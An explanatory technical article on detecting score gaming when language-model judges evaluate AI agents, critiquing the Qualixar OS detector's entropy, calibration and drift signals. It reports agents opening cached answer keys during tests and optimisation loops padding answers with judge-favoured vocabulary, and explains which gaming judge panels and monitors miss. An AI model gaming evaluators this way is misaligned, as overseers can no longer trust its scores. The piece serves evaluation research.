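# Detecting gamed scores when language models judge AI agents: entropy signals, calibration signals and how many evaluations they need

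## How language-model judges score agents, and how the scores come to be gamed

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, usually with tools such as web search or file access. Its output may be a research report, a change to a program or a marked-up contract. Checking such work by hand is slow, so many developers have a second language model, called a *judge*, read the output and score it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the practice, reports that these scores are now used to compare models, to provide the reward signal in reinforcement learning (training that reinforces high-scoring outputs) and to curate synthetic training data on a large scale.

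The score is a *proxy*: it stands in for the quality people want. *Gaming* means raising the score without a matching rise in quality, whether or not anyone intends it. Some monitoring systems look for gaming in the scores themselves, by tracking how much judges disagree and how well their confidence matches how often they are right.

### Judges, rubrics and panels

A judge usually works from a rubric, a list of criteria that a good output should meet. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, the judge marks each weighted criterion pass or fail. The score is the total weight of the criteria passed divided by the total weight of all criteria, so a report that passes criteria weighted 3 and 2 and fails one weighted 5 gets 0.5. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) points out that a single overall mark on a long output easily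 hides a critical error, so itemised marking matters more for agents than for short answers. Some newer judges are also agents that run their own checks and use the results before giving a verdict.

A *panel* is several judges scoring the same output. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Qualixar OS*, describes a platform for running teams of agents whose default rubric gives correctness a weight of 0.4, completeness 0.3, quality 0.2 and safety 0.1. The panel's verdict is approve, revise or reject, and the platform offers several rules for reaching it:

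- Under a weighted majority, stronger models have heavier votes. The panel approves if the weighted sum exceeds 0.5, asks for revision between 0.3 and 0.5, and rejects below that.
- Under a supermajority rule, more than two thirds of the judges must agree, and otherwise the verdict is revise. With three judges this amounts to unanimity.
- Under a leader rule, one judge proposes a verdict, the others confirm or reject it, and the leader's verdict breaks ties.

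A rejected output goes back to the component that designs the agent team, which tries again up to five times before a human takes over.

Each extra judge adds less evidence than an independent one would, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) equates a panel of ten with 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agree. An output that exploits a weakness the judges share can therefore mislead the whole panel.

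### A contract-review agent with three judges

An agent's ordinary work might be to review commercial contracts. For each clause, it decides whether the text breaks the company's rules, quotes the offending passage and gives a reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running such systems in production, with ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases each. Nine of the suites covered legal and commercial document review.

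Suppose the agent answers correctly for 80% of clauses, so its true accuracy is 0.8. A panel of three judges reads each answer. Each judge returns approve, revise or reject, together with a confidence between 0 and 1 that the answer is correct. An *evaluation* is one scoring of one answer by the panel. Another language model, the optimiser, rewrites the agent's prompt, runs the agent again and keeps the new prompt if the judges' average score goes up. This is an *optimisation loop*, a process that changes an agent and keeps the changes that score higher.

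Nobody in this loop consults *trusted labels*, which are verdicts from a source independent of the judges, such as a lawyer's reading of the clause. The people running it see the judges' score but do not know the 0.8.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now usually stated more broadly as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

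*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the score equals quality plus random error, picking the highest scorer selects for both quality and luck. If the optimiser tries ten equally good prompts on the contract agent, one will come out on top, perhaps because the judges happened to score its answers leniently, and the loop will record an improvement that does not exist. Noise can also lead the loop to accept a harmful change. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works through a change that lowers true quality by an amount *e*, measured with normally distributed noise of standard deviation *e*. The loop accepts the change only when the noise exceeds *e*, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement overstates the true effect by 1.53*e* on average, so the agent appears to gain roughly 0.53*e* when it has lost *e*.

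The damage noise does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed error produces only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and quality correlate negatively among the top scores. A judge that is usually accurate but occasionally gives full marks to nonsense looks more like the second case.

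*Extremal* Goodhart arises when optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range where the proxy worked. In ordinary contract reviews, answers that cite more of the company's rules may well be more careful, so judges that reward citations will mostly be right. If a prompt makes the agent cite thirty rules for every clause, its answers fall outside that range and the citations become padding. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect in trained models. Strong optimisation produces kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial features then dominate the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

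*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an optimiser increases something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length correlates with quality, but lengthening an answer does not make it informative. The same happened with vocabulary in one of the production loops that Wahi ran for contract review, where the optimiser made the agent wrap every reason in boilerplate full of terms that the judge rewarded. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

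In *adversarial* Goodhart, a second party with its own goals acts on the proxy. The contract agent would be doing this if it found the file of expected answers and copied from it. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not test this variant because its models were too weak for it. By 2026, Wahi's agents had opened cached answer keys during test runs.

### Why a simple loop is enough

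Only the adversarial variant requires an agent that does something like cheating; the others can arise from a search procedure alone. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of raising a score: training the model's weights, selecting among several outputs, and rewriting a prompt that later runs reuse. In all three, keeping the high scorers can be enough to concentrate the system's behaviour on the judge's errors, even if the optimiser has no representation of those errors.

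Suppose the contract agent's judges slightly over-reward the phrase "material breach". Of twenty rewritten prompts, three encourage the phrase and score a little higher than they should. The loop keeps one of them and produces the next twenty from it. After a few rounds, the phrase appears in nearly every answer, without any change to model weights or any intent to deceive. The agent then uses the new prompt for every future contract, which spreads the fault, though a person can at least read the prompt.

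In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays over five rounds and also judge them. The model's parameters did not change. The judge's scores rose and then levelled off above those that human raters gave using the same rubric, and in the last round the human scores fell. The effect was milder with GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect can happen than of its size today.

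*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) found similar behaviour in automatic prompt optimisers. One optimiser changed a requirement of "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", and another edit banned words that the task had never excluded. A language-model judge flagged such tricks in 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, an established optimiser, and in 37% of those from PrefPO, the method the paper introduces. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, and no human study confirmed its flags, so the difference between the two methods is more trustworthy than either percentage.

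### When a proxy is open to gaming

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. They compare *policies*, a policy being a complete way of behaving; for the contract agent, each version of the prompt produces one. Write J for the average score a policy earns. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, A and B, such that

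J_proxy(B) > J_proxy(A) while J_true(B) < J_true(A).

Moving from A to B raises the proxy score but lowers the true value. Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the second plan is worth twice as much to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a plan above one that is worth more to the owner, so it is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen.

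A judge's score is hackable if it ranks even one prompt above a more accurate one. For example, judges might give 0.70 to a prompt with accuracy 0.80 and 0.78 to a prompt with accuracy 0.76. Their score is then hackable even if the optimiser never finds the second prompt. Across all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. For any finite set of policies, some useful unhackable pair of reward functions exists, but the designer of a judge isn't given that pair. It seems safest to assume that any judge's score is hackable in this sense and to ask whether a given optimisation loop is exploiting it.

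Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less strict test, described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). By this test, a proxy that correlates with the true goal under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true goal than the reference policy. For the contract agent, the natural reference is the original prompt. Both definitions require quality to fall, but gaming also includes cases where it doesn't, such as a loop that fills the answers with favoured vocabulary and leaves accuracy at 0.8.

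### Entropy, calibration and the errors of a detector

*Verdict entropy* measures how spread out a set of verdicts is. The formula is Shannon's:

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of judges giving each verdict and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. If all three judges approve an answer, H is 0. If two approve and one asks for revision, H = −(2/3 × ln 2/3 + 1/3 × ln 1/3) = 0.64 nats. If each gives a different verdict, H is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Three judges with three verdicts can produce no other values on a single answer, so a monitor has to average over many answers to get a finer reading.

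The *calibration gap* is the average stated confidence minus the share of outputs that are correct. Suppose the judges' average confidence over 50 answers is 0.90 and trusted labels show that 40 are correct. The gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. If the optimiser then finds a more persuasive style that raises confidence to 0.96 without changing accuracy, the gap grows to 0.16. *Calibration drift* is a change over time in this gap or in how often a judge agrees with trusted labels.

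A detector computes such signals from a *window* of the most recent evaluations, such as the 50 answers above, and warns when they cross a threshold. Chance alone can move the signals. An agent whose true accuracy is still 0.8 may get only 36 of 50 answers right in an unlucky stretch, which raises the gap from 0.10 to 0.18 without any gaming. If the threshold is 0.15, the result is a *false alarm*. *Power* is the probability that the detector warns when gaming of a given size is taking place. A detector that would catch a particular amount of gaming in 60 out of 100 windows has a power of 0.6 against that amount. Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and power.

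*Detection delay* is how long gaming goes on before the warning, measured in evaluations or in time. A delay of 30 evaluations may last an hour on a busy system, but it takes six weeks on one that reviews five clauses a week.

### What a rising score leaves open

Suppose the judges' score for the contract agent rises from 0.80 to 0.90 over a month. If true quality is measured on the same scale, the score equals true quality plus a *proxy gap*, the amount by which the judges overrate the work. Accuracy may have risen to 0.90 with no gap, or it may have stayed at 0.80 while a gap of 0.10 opened up. The score alone cannot distinguish these cases, however long it is tracked. Wahi writes that the gain from the vocabulary trick in his production loop was "indistinguishable, on the scoreboard, from a real one".

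A high score does not by itself indicate gaming. A judge that scores every answer 0.1 too high still ranks the prompts correctly, so a loop that follows its scores still improves the prompts. The inflation does harm when the changes the loop selects widen the gap between the judge's scores and the answers' true quality.

Scoring the winning prompt again on fresh clauses removes the part of the gain that came from luck, but not the part that came from a systematic weakness in the judges. Judges that over-reward "material breach" will do so on the fresh clauses too. Trusted labels would expose the weakness, but producing them takes expert time, which the judges are usually there to save. Verdict entropy can be computed without labels, but the calibration gap needs them because one of the two quantities it compares is the share of answers that are correct. Bhardwaj's platform includes a detector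 that monitors both entropy and the calibration gap.

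## A published detector and its stated minimum of 50 evaluations

Qualixar OS runs its gaming detector beside an optimisation loop in which judges decide what to keep. Its Forge component uses a language model to read each task and design a team of agents for it. The design sets each agent's role, tools and model, as well as the team's *topology*, the pattern in which the agents pass work to one another.

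Bhardwaj's platform allows up to five redesigns after a rejection. Forge first keeps the topology and adjusts roles and prompts to fit the judges' feedback. Once the redesign count reaches three, it must pick a different topology. If the cost passes three times the budget, the task goes to a person before all five are used. According to the README Bhardwaj published with the software in April 2026, the next team's prompt includes the feedback, which lists specific issues with severity ratings and suggested improvements. This is useful if the judges are right about the work, but if they over-reward a phrase such as "material breach", the next team learns from the feedback to use it.

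A slower loop runs across tasks. When Forge has a good enough stored design for the type of task, it adapts that design instead of starting afresh. A reinforcement-learning component records a reward after each task and recommends the topology that has performed best so far. A team that the judges scored highly on this month's contracts therefore influences how next month's contracts are reviewed.

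Within a single task, the judges score at most six outputs (the original and up to five redesigns). This is too few to fill a window of 50, so the detector can only catch gaming that persists from task to task. The loop cannot raise its scores by softening the rubrics, because a person must approve any change to them, but it can still learn to produce outputs that the judges favor.

### The four signals

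The detector monitors four signals. Operators can change the thresholds, and the defaults that Bhardwaj gives are these:

- Entropy across judge models: the detector warns when it falls below 0.3.
- Calibration: the detector warns when the calibration gap exceeds 0.15 over a window of 50 evaluations.
- Score inflation: the detector warns when judges' scores keep rising, and rise by more than 1.5 times as much as a reward model predicts.
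- Diversity collapse: the detector looks for redesigned teams that converge on a few configurations the judges like. This signal has no published formula or threshold.

The stated minimum of 50 evaluations applies to the first two signals, entropy and calibration. The entropy rule is hard to interpret as written because it links low entropy to disagreement among judges, but disagreement raises entropy. The calibration rule needs trusted labels. The other two signals have neither problem, so they look easier to use.

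### Score inflation and the model that predicts it

A *reward model* here is whatever the reinforcement-learning component uses to predict how much reward a design will earn. Suppose the judges' average score for the contract-review agent goes from 0.70 to 0.74, 0.79 and then 0.85, a total rise of 0.15. If the reward model predicted a rise of 0.08, the limit is 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.12 and the detector warns. If it predicted 0.12, the limit is 0.18 and the detector does not warn.

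The rule requires scores to increase monotonically, so a single dip breaks the pattern. This keeps false alarms rare, because six scores that vary only by chance come out in rising order once in 720 tries. It also greatly reduces the rule's power to detect gaming. Suppose gaming adds 0.02 to the score at each step, and each measured score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Any one step goes up about 61% of the time, and all five go up less than 9% of the time. Averaging 25 outputs into each score would cut the noise to 0.01, but the chance of an unbroken rise would still be at most about 66%, and the six scores would take 150 evaluations.

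Comparing the actual rise with a predicted one causes problems when the predicted rise is zero and when the actual improvement is large. If the reward model predicts no improvement, the limit is zero and even a small, steady rise triggers a warning. Bhardwaj also caps the growth of the reward signal at 0.15 per iteration to keep the system from changing too fast. If the predicted rise is subject to the same cap, the rule never allows a rise of more than 0.225 in one step. A redesign that repaired a broken agent and raised its score from 0.5 to 0.8 would then look like gaming.

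A more basic weakness is that the reward model may learn from the same judges. The platform records a "composite reward" after the judges have scored the output, and although Bhardwaj does not list its components, the order of the steps suggests that the judges' verdicts are among them. Suppose judges' scores make up a share *w* of the reward, the rest of the reward doesn't change, and the model has learned to predict the reward accurately. A rise of Δ in the judges' scores then produces a predicted rise of *w*Δ, and the detector warns when

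Δ > 1.5 × *w*Δ, which simplifies to *w* < 2/3.

The condition no longer depends on the size of the rise or its cause. With *w* at 0.8 the detector never warns about a steady rise, however much of it comes from padding, while with *w* at 0.5 it warns about every steady rise, including one that comes from better contract review. A warning is more likely while the model's predictions still lag behind the judges' scores, but they also lag when the scores rise because of real improvements.

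A reward model trained on trusted labels would not have this problem, because its prediction would follow the agent's real accuracy. If the judges' score rose faster than that prediction, it would be decent evidence of a growing proxy gap. But those labels would cost money, and the signal would lose its advantage over the calibration rule. The signal may not be available at all in the platform's lighter "Companion" mode, which switches reinforcement learning off.

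### Convergence is also what success looks like

Low diversity is a reasonable warning sign, because a loop that gives every redesigned team the same roles and topology may have found a formula that judges reward. But a loop that works should also converge. If a simple chain of three agents is the best way to review contracts, Forge should settle on it, and the stored designs and topology recommendations exist to make that happen. Convergence therefore shows only that the loop has found something the judges reward, which the rising score had already shown.

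Successful gaming may also leave this signal with too little data, because Forge redesigns a team only after a rejection. Once the contract agent has learned the vocabulary the judges favour, they approve its first attempt and there are no redesigned teams to compare. On tasks that do fail, Forge must switch topology from the third redesign onwards, which adds variety whether or not the loop is still exploring.

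How well the signal works depends on what counts as a configuration. A count of topologies would miss the vocabulary trick, because agents in any arrangement can write "material breach". Bhardwaj also describes a memory guard that keeps at least one successful design for each topology, so that the system doesn't forget how to use it. A detector that checks the library of stored designs would therefore find variety even if every recent task had used one design.

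### What happens after a warning

The detector sorts its findings into four risk levels: none, low, medium and high. At medium, the system logs a warning and rotates the judge model. At high, it discards the current round of evaluation and repeats it with a new panel. Bhardwaj doesn't explain how the four signals combine into a level, so it is unclear whether a medium rating requires one crossed threshold or several.

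Both responses replace the judges and leave the agent alone. That makes sense if the agent has exploited a quirk of one judge model, but it helps much less with errors that judges tend to share. The replacement should at least be a different model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules rather than a judge. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together in 90% of the cases where either failed. Giving the second agent a different model weakened this link significantly, but choosing one from another vendor brought no significant further reduction. These agents were doing tasks, not judging, so the figures may not carry over to judges, but they are a reason to doubt a new panel built from copies of the old models.

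Replacing the judges also doesn't undo the effects of earlier scores. By the time the detector issues a warning, the reinforcement-learning component has recorded rewards for the gamed designs, and the library may have stored them as successes. The published responses don't include removing those rewards or library entries. If the contract agent has been padding its reasons for a month, a new panel may reject the next padded answer, but Forge will still start the following task from the design that produced that answer.

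### A drift monitor with a threshold it can hardly reach

A companion module monitors each judge's scores over time. It stores a reference distribution of the judge's scores, P₀, and compares it with the current distribution, Pₜ, using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. This is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To compute it, take the average of the two distributions, M = (P₀ + Pₜ)/2, and then

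JSD = ½ D(P₀‖M) + ½ D(Pₜ‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ p log(p/m).

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Bhardwaj sets the threshold at 0.877. A judge whose divergence exceeds it temporarily loses its vote. If at least half the judges exceed it at once, the system recalibrates and draws new reference distributions from a held-out set of evaluations.

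The divergence is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.693 with natural logarithms, or 1 with logarithms to base 2. Half of M consists of P₀, so p is never more than twice m, and log(p/m) never exceeds log 2. The same holds for Pₜ. If the software uses natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.877 is above the maximum, so the monitor never raises an alert.

If the divergence is measured in bits, the monitor can fire, but only after a change extreme enough to exceed the 0.877 threshold. If a judge used to approve half the contract answers, ask for revisions on 30% and reject 20%, and now approves everything, it has become useless, but the divergence is only 0.31 bits. Even a judge that went from rejecting 98% of answers to approving 98% would reach only 0.86. The divergence in bits is never larger than the share of probability that the two distributions do not have in common, so they must overlap by less than 12.3%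 to exceed the threshold.

These examples treat the three verdicts as the whole distribution. The monitor compares scores, so its result depends on how finely it groups them, which Bhardwaj does not specify. If a judge's scores all sat between 0.80 and 0.89 and now all sit between 0.90 and 0.99, groups of width 0.1 would show no overlap and the monitor would fire. Very fine groups would make almost any two small samples look different. The same threshold could therefore ignore ordinary drift under one grouping and fire on noise under another, so it is not much use until someone chooses a grouping and tests it.

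Even a well-chosen threshold would not identify the cause of a shift, since better work from the agent also changes the scores. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the monitor may also miss later problems if the judge was already behaving abnormally during the reference period.

### Where 0.877 comes from

Bhardwaj states that the threshold came from calibration across 18,000 agent sessions and cites an earlier framework for it, described in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, February 2026). A contract here is a list of rules for an agent, such as keeping a professional tone or never revealing personal data, with steps for recovering when the agent breaks a minor rule. Software checks the rules at every turn of a conversation.

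That paper does use the symbol Θ, but for something else. It defines Θ as a reliability index for agents:

Θ = α₁C + α₂(1 − D) + α₃ × 1/(1 + E) + α₄S.

C is the average share of rules the agent follows, and D is its average drift. E measures how hard it is for the agent to recover from a violation. S compares compliance under stress with compliance in normal conditions. The four weights add up to 1, and in the sequel Bhardwaj and colleagues give default values of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20.

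In a case Bhardwaj reports, GPT-5.2 followed all its hard rules and 83.1% of its soft ones, an average of 0.916, and its drift was 0.084. With the default weights and the last two terms at their maximum of 1, the index is 0.35 × 0.916 + 0.25 × 0.916 + 0.40 = 0.949, which matches the reported value.

Higher is better on this index. The agents running under full contracts scored between 0.881 and 0.967 across the experiments, so 0.877 would be an unremarkable, slightly low result. The drift monitor in Qualixar OS instead treats 0.877 as a level of divergence above which something has gone wrong. The contracts framework also uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as one ingredient of D, but applies it to an agent's actions, whereas Qualixar OS applies it to a judge's scores. The framework's drift thresholds are separate, written with a small θ, and each deployment sets their values. The most likely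 explanation, inferred from the definitions, is that a value on the reliability index ended up as a threshold for a different quantity. Whatever its origin, the arithmetic above makes the threshold doubtful.

The number of sessions doesn't match either. The experiments in Bhardwaj's February paper add up to 1,980 sessions: 420 comparing agents with and without contracts, 240 longer conversations, 720 under adversarial pressure and 600 with parts of the contract removed. All used the same ten financial-advice tasks. The 18,000 tasks in the sequel are closer to the claimed figure, but that study appeared in August 2026, four months after Qualixar OS, and was about whether agents fail together.

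The reliability index is itself a proxy that can rise without any improvement. When Bhardwaj removed the soft rules from GPT-5.2's contract, the index went up from 0.949 to 0.975 because the agent had fewer rules to violate. He warns of this result that less monitoring produces better-looking numbers without better behaviour.

### What the tests covered

Bhardwaj reports 2,821 passing software tests, but no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the gaming detector. The tests are evidence that the code works as its developer intended, but they don't show whether an entropy below 0.3 or a calibration gap above 0.15 accompanies gaming in practice. He writes that he chose the defaults conservatively to keep false alarms low. They may do so, but he gives no measurements that would let readers check.

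Two experiments used larger parts of the platform. In the first, GPT-5.4-mini completed all 20 tasks correctly, at an average cost of $0.000039 per task. The tasks covered factual recall, arithmetic, multi-step inference and probability, and involved no web browsing or file handling. Because every answer was correct, there was no gap between score and quality for a detector to find.

The second experiment tested whether the loop of design, judging and learning improves results. It ran ten tasks for three iterations each in a simplified simulation. Three of the ten tasks improved, but the mean score fell from 0.564 to 0.519, a change that was not statistically significant (p = 0.578). Six tasks counted as converged, meaning they scored at least 0.8. If those are final scores, the other four tasks must have averaged below 0.1 for the overall mean to be 0.519. Bhardwaj treats this as a negative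 preliminary result and attributes it to the simplified set-up. The experiment provides almost no evidence about gaming, because the scores did not rise and nobody measured true quality separately.

Neither experiment reached the detector's stated minimum of 50 evaluations. If each judged output counts as one evaluation, the first experiment produced 20 and the second 30. A test of the detector would need to run well past 50 evaluations, introduce gaming of a known size at a known point, and include comparison runs without gaming to count false alarms.

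### The stated limitation and the public code

Bhardwaj lists as a limitation that the detector needs at least 50 evaluations before its entropy and calibration signals are reliable. He adds that where tasks are infrequent, the window "may be too large to catch early metric gaming". Fifty is also the default length of the calibration window. He offers no calculation for the figure, so it is unclear whether it is the right number.

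It is unclear what counts as one of the 50 evaluations. If each judged output counts once, a team that reviews five clauses a week waits ten weeks for a first reliable signal. If each judge's verdict counts separately, a panel of three reaches 50 after 17 outputs, in under four weeks, but with much less independent evidence than 50 separate outputs would provide. A redesign that uses nine difficult tasks with six attempts each complicates the count further, because its 54 evaluations would cover only nine problems.

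The source code is public, and the Qualixar OS paper names the 290-line module that contains the detector. In the README for version 2.2.3, Bhardwaj describes the judges and confirms the limit of five redesigns, but does not mention the detector. Neither document specifies whether the software computes entropy from the judges' verdicts on one output or from verdicts pooled across the window. It is also unclear what the detector does before it has 50 evaluations. It might give no warnings, in which case these two signals would not protect a new deployment during its first 50 outputs. Or it might compute the signals from the evaluations it has so far, in which case an operator could get a warning based on ten evaluations, with nothing to show that it is less reliable than one based on 50.

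## What entropy across judges can and cannot show

Bhardwaj's entropy rule, which triggers a warning when entropy falls below 0.3, is meant to catch an agent that has learned to please one judge. The rule links low entropy to disagreement, but when a panel forms its verdict, the platform treats higher Shannon entropy as more disagreement.

The rule could still make sense if the software computes entropy from something other than a panel's votes. Three calculations are plausible: the entropy of the votes on one answer, the entropy of each judge's share of the total score, and the entropy of verdicts pooled over a window. They behave very differently on the contract-review agent. Values below are in nats.

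### Votes on one answer

The entropy across three judges can only be 0, 0.64 or 1.10. Only 0 is below 0.3, so the rule triggers a warning exactly when all three judges agree.

Other panel sizes that the platform allows give the same result. It permits at most two judges in its lighter mode and five in its full mode. Two judges produce 0 or 0.69. With five, the smallest value above zero comes from a split of four to one:

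H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50.

With a single dissenter, entropy falls below 0.3 only if the panel has at least 12 judges. Switching to base-2 logarithms doesn't help, because it makes every non-zero value larger.

A rule that flags unanimous verdicts would flag most ordinary work. If three judges can only approve or reject, and each independently gives the right verdict on 90% of answers, they will all agree on 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% of answers without any gaming. If their accuracy rises to 95%, they will all agree on 86%, so better judges produce more false alarms. Real panels are unanimous less often when they are large and the material is ambiguous. Even so, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, although nobody was trying to fool them.

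### Shares of the total score

The software could instead divide each judge's score by the sum of all the scores and treat the results as probabilities. Three equal scores then become probabilities of one third each, which give the maximum entropy, ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If one judge scores the answer much higher than the others, the entropy falls. This calculation fits Bhardwaj's description best, because divergence lowers the entropy.

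The threshold is the problem. If one judge holds a share *x* and the other two split the rest equally, the rule warns when

−*x* ln *x* − (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/2) < 0.3,

which requires *x* to be above 0.93. Even if one of the other judges gives zero, *x* must exceed 0.91. Scores of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.03 would just qualify. Scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 are about as divided as a panel is likely to get, but their entropy is 0.60, twice the threshold. If no judge ever scores an answer below 0.3, the entropy cannot fall below 0.92.

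A threshold near 1.0 would work better because it would catch scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, whose entropy is 0.95. But subtracting the middle score from the highest would give an operator much the same information and be easier to interpret.

### Verdicts pooled over a window

The software might also collect all the verdicts in a window and compute the entropy of the whole set. If the judges use only two verdicts, the entropy falls below 0.3 when one verdict makes up more than about 91% of the set. If they use all three, and the two rarer ones are equally common, the threshold is 93%. In a window of 50 panel verdicts with no requests for revision, 46 approvals trigger the warning but 45 do not.

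This version at least responds to a loop that wins approval for nearly everything. Suppose the panel initially approves the 80% of contract answers that are correct, so the entropy is 0.50. The agent then learns a persuasive style, and the panel approves 95% of its answers although only 80% are still correct. The entropy falls to 0.20, which triggers the detector. But the entropy would also have fallen to 0.20 if the agent's accuracy had really risen to 95%. The detector would also be triggered by a very poor agent if the panel rejected more than 91% of its answers.

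Entropy checks miss score inflation that stops at 90% approval, even if the agent's accuracy is only 60%. Entropy estimates from small windows also tend to be too low, which adds false alarms near the threshold.

### One judge fooled, or all three

An agent that games a panel by exploiting a quirk of one judge raises disagreement, because that judge's verdicts move away from the others. Disagreement stays the same or falls if the agent instead exploits a bias that all the judges share, because their verdicts then move together.

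Suppose the contract agent answers 100 clauses, 80 of them correctly. At first, all three judges approve the correct answers with a score of 0.9 and reject the wrong ones with a score of 0.3. The agent could then find wording that makes one judge approve the 20 wrong answers with a score of 0.9, find wording that makes all three judges do so, or answer all 100 clauses correctly.

| Situation | Votes on each answer | Score shares on each answer | Pooled verdicts |
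|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0 on all 100 | 1.10 on all 100 | 0.50 |
| One judge fooled | 0 on 80, 0.64 on 20 | 1.10 on 80, 0.95 on 20 | 0.39 |
| All judges fooled | 0 on all 100 | 1.10 on all 100 | 0 |
| All answers correct | 0 on all 100 | 1.10 on all 100 | 0 |

When one judge is fooled, the entropy of the votes rises, so a low-entropy warning becomes less likely. Warning about high entropy instead would fix that. The entropy of score shares does fall, but it stays far above 0.3 and doesn't trigger a warning. The entropy of pooled verdicts doesn't trigger one here either.

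The last two rows of the table are identical because the judges give the same verdicts and scores when they are all fooled as when the agent has become perfect. No statistic computed from those verdicts and scores can distinguish the two cases. The pooled rule triggers a warning when all the judges are fooled, but it would trigger the same warning for a perfect agent.

An optimisation loop is also more likely to find gaming that entropy doesn't detect. Fooling one judge on the 20 wrong answers raises the average approval rate from 0.80 to 0.87, while fooling all three raises it to 1.00. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring agent will therefore select one that exploits a bias shared by all three judges, if it finds one. If the loop uses the majority verdict instead of the average, fooling only one judge doesn't raise the score.

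Entropy also doesn't show which judge dissents. A vote of two to one has an entropy of 0.64 whether one judge has been fooled or two have, although the majority verdict is right in the first case and wrong in the second. To identify a fooled judge, an operator would need to track each judge's approval rate over time. If judge A's rate rises from 80% to 100% while the others stay at 80%, A is the most likely to have been fooled.

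### Disagreement as a reason to look closer

Even so, disagreement helps show which answers a person should check. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each item had labels from 100 human annotators. When all nine judges agreed, they matched the human majority on 90.9% of items. When at least one dissented, the panel's majority matched it on only 63.1%. The judges disagreed on all but about 29 of the panel's roughly 280 errors.

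However, at least one judge dissented on 681 of the 1,000 items, so checking only the items with a dissent would save little work. Panel entropy correlated moderately (−0.34) with whether the majority was right. It also correlated with disagreement among the human annotators (0.30), so some of the entropy reflects ambiguous items. The contract agent's judges might therefore disagree more in a month when the company receives a batch of badly drafted contracts.

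Those figures also come from items that nobody had optimised against the panel. An optimisation loop selects answers that the judges approve, including wrong ones that they approve unanimously. Errors without disagreement made up 10% of all errors in those figures, but their share could be much larger under optimisation.

### How often judges are wrong together

How much this matters depends on how often judges share mistakes. Researchers usually measure this by marking each judge right or wrong on every item and calculating the correlation between judges' errors. If the average correlation is ρ, a panel of *n* judges provides about as much information as

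n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.39 limits even a huge panel to about 2.6 effective judges. The formula describes how precisely the panel estimates an average. It does not predict how often the majority will be right.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* includes a panel much like the contract agent's, made up of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Across 400 pairs of responses, the judges picked the better one 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. At an 8% error rate, that correlation means that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 = 0.595), compared with 8% if the judges were independent.

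Using judges from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. In the same study, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The three most correlated pairs in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel to validate synthetic labels for online shopping, found a larger benefit from mixing model families, with an error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But its 21 judge configurations amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes.

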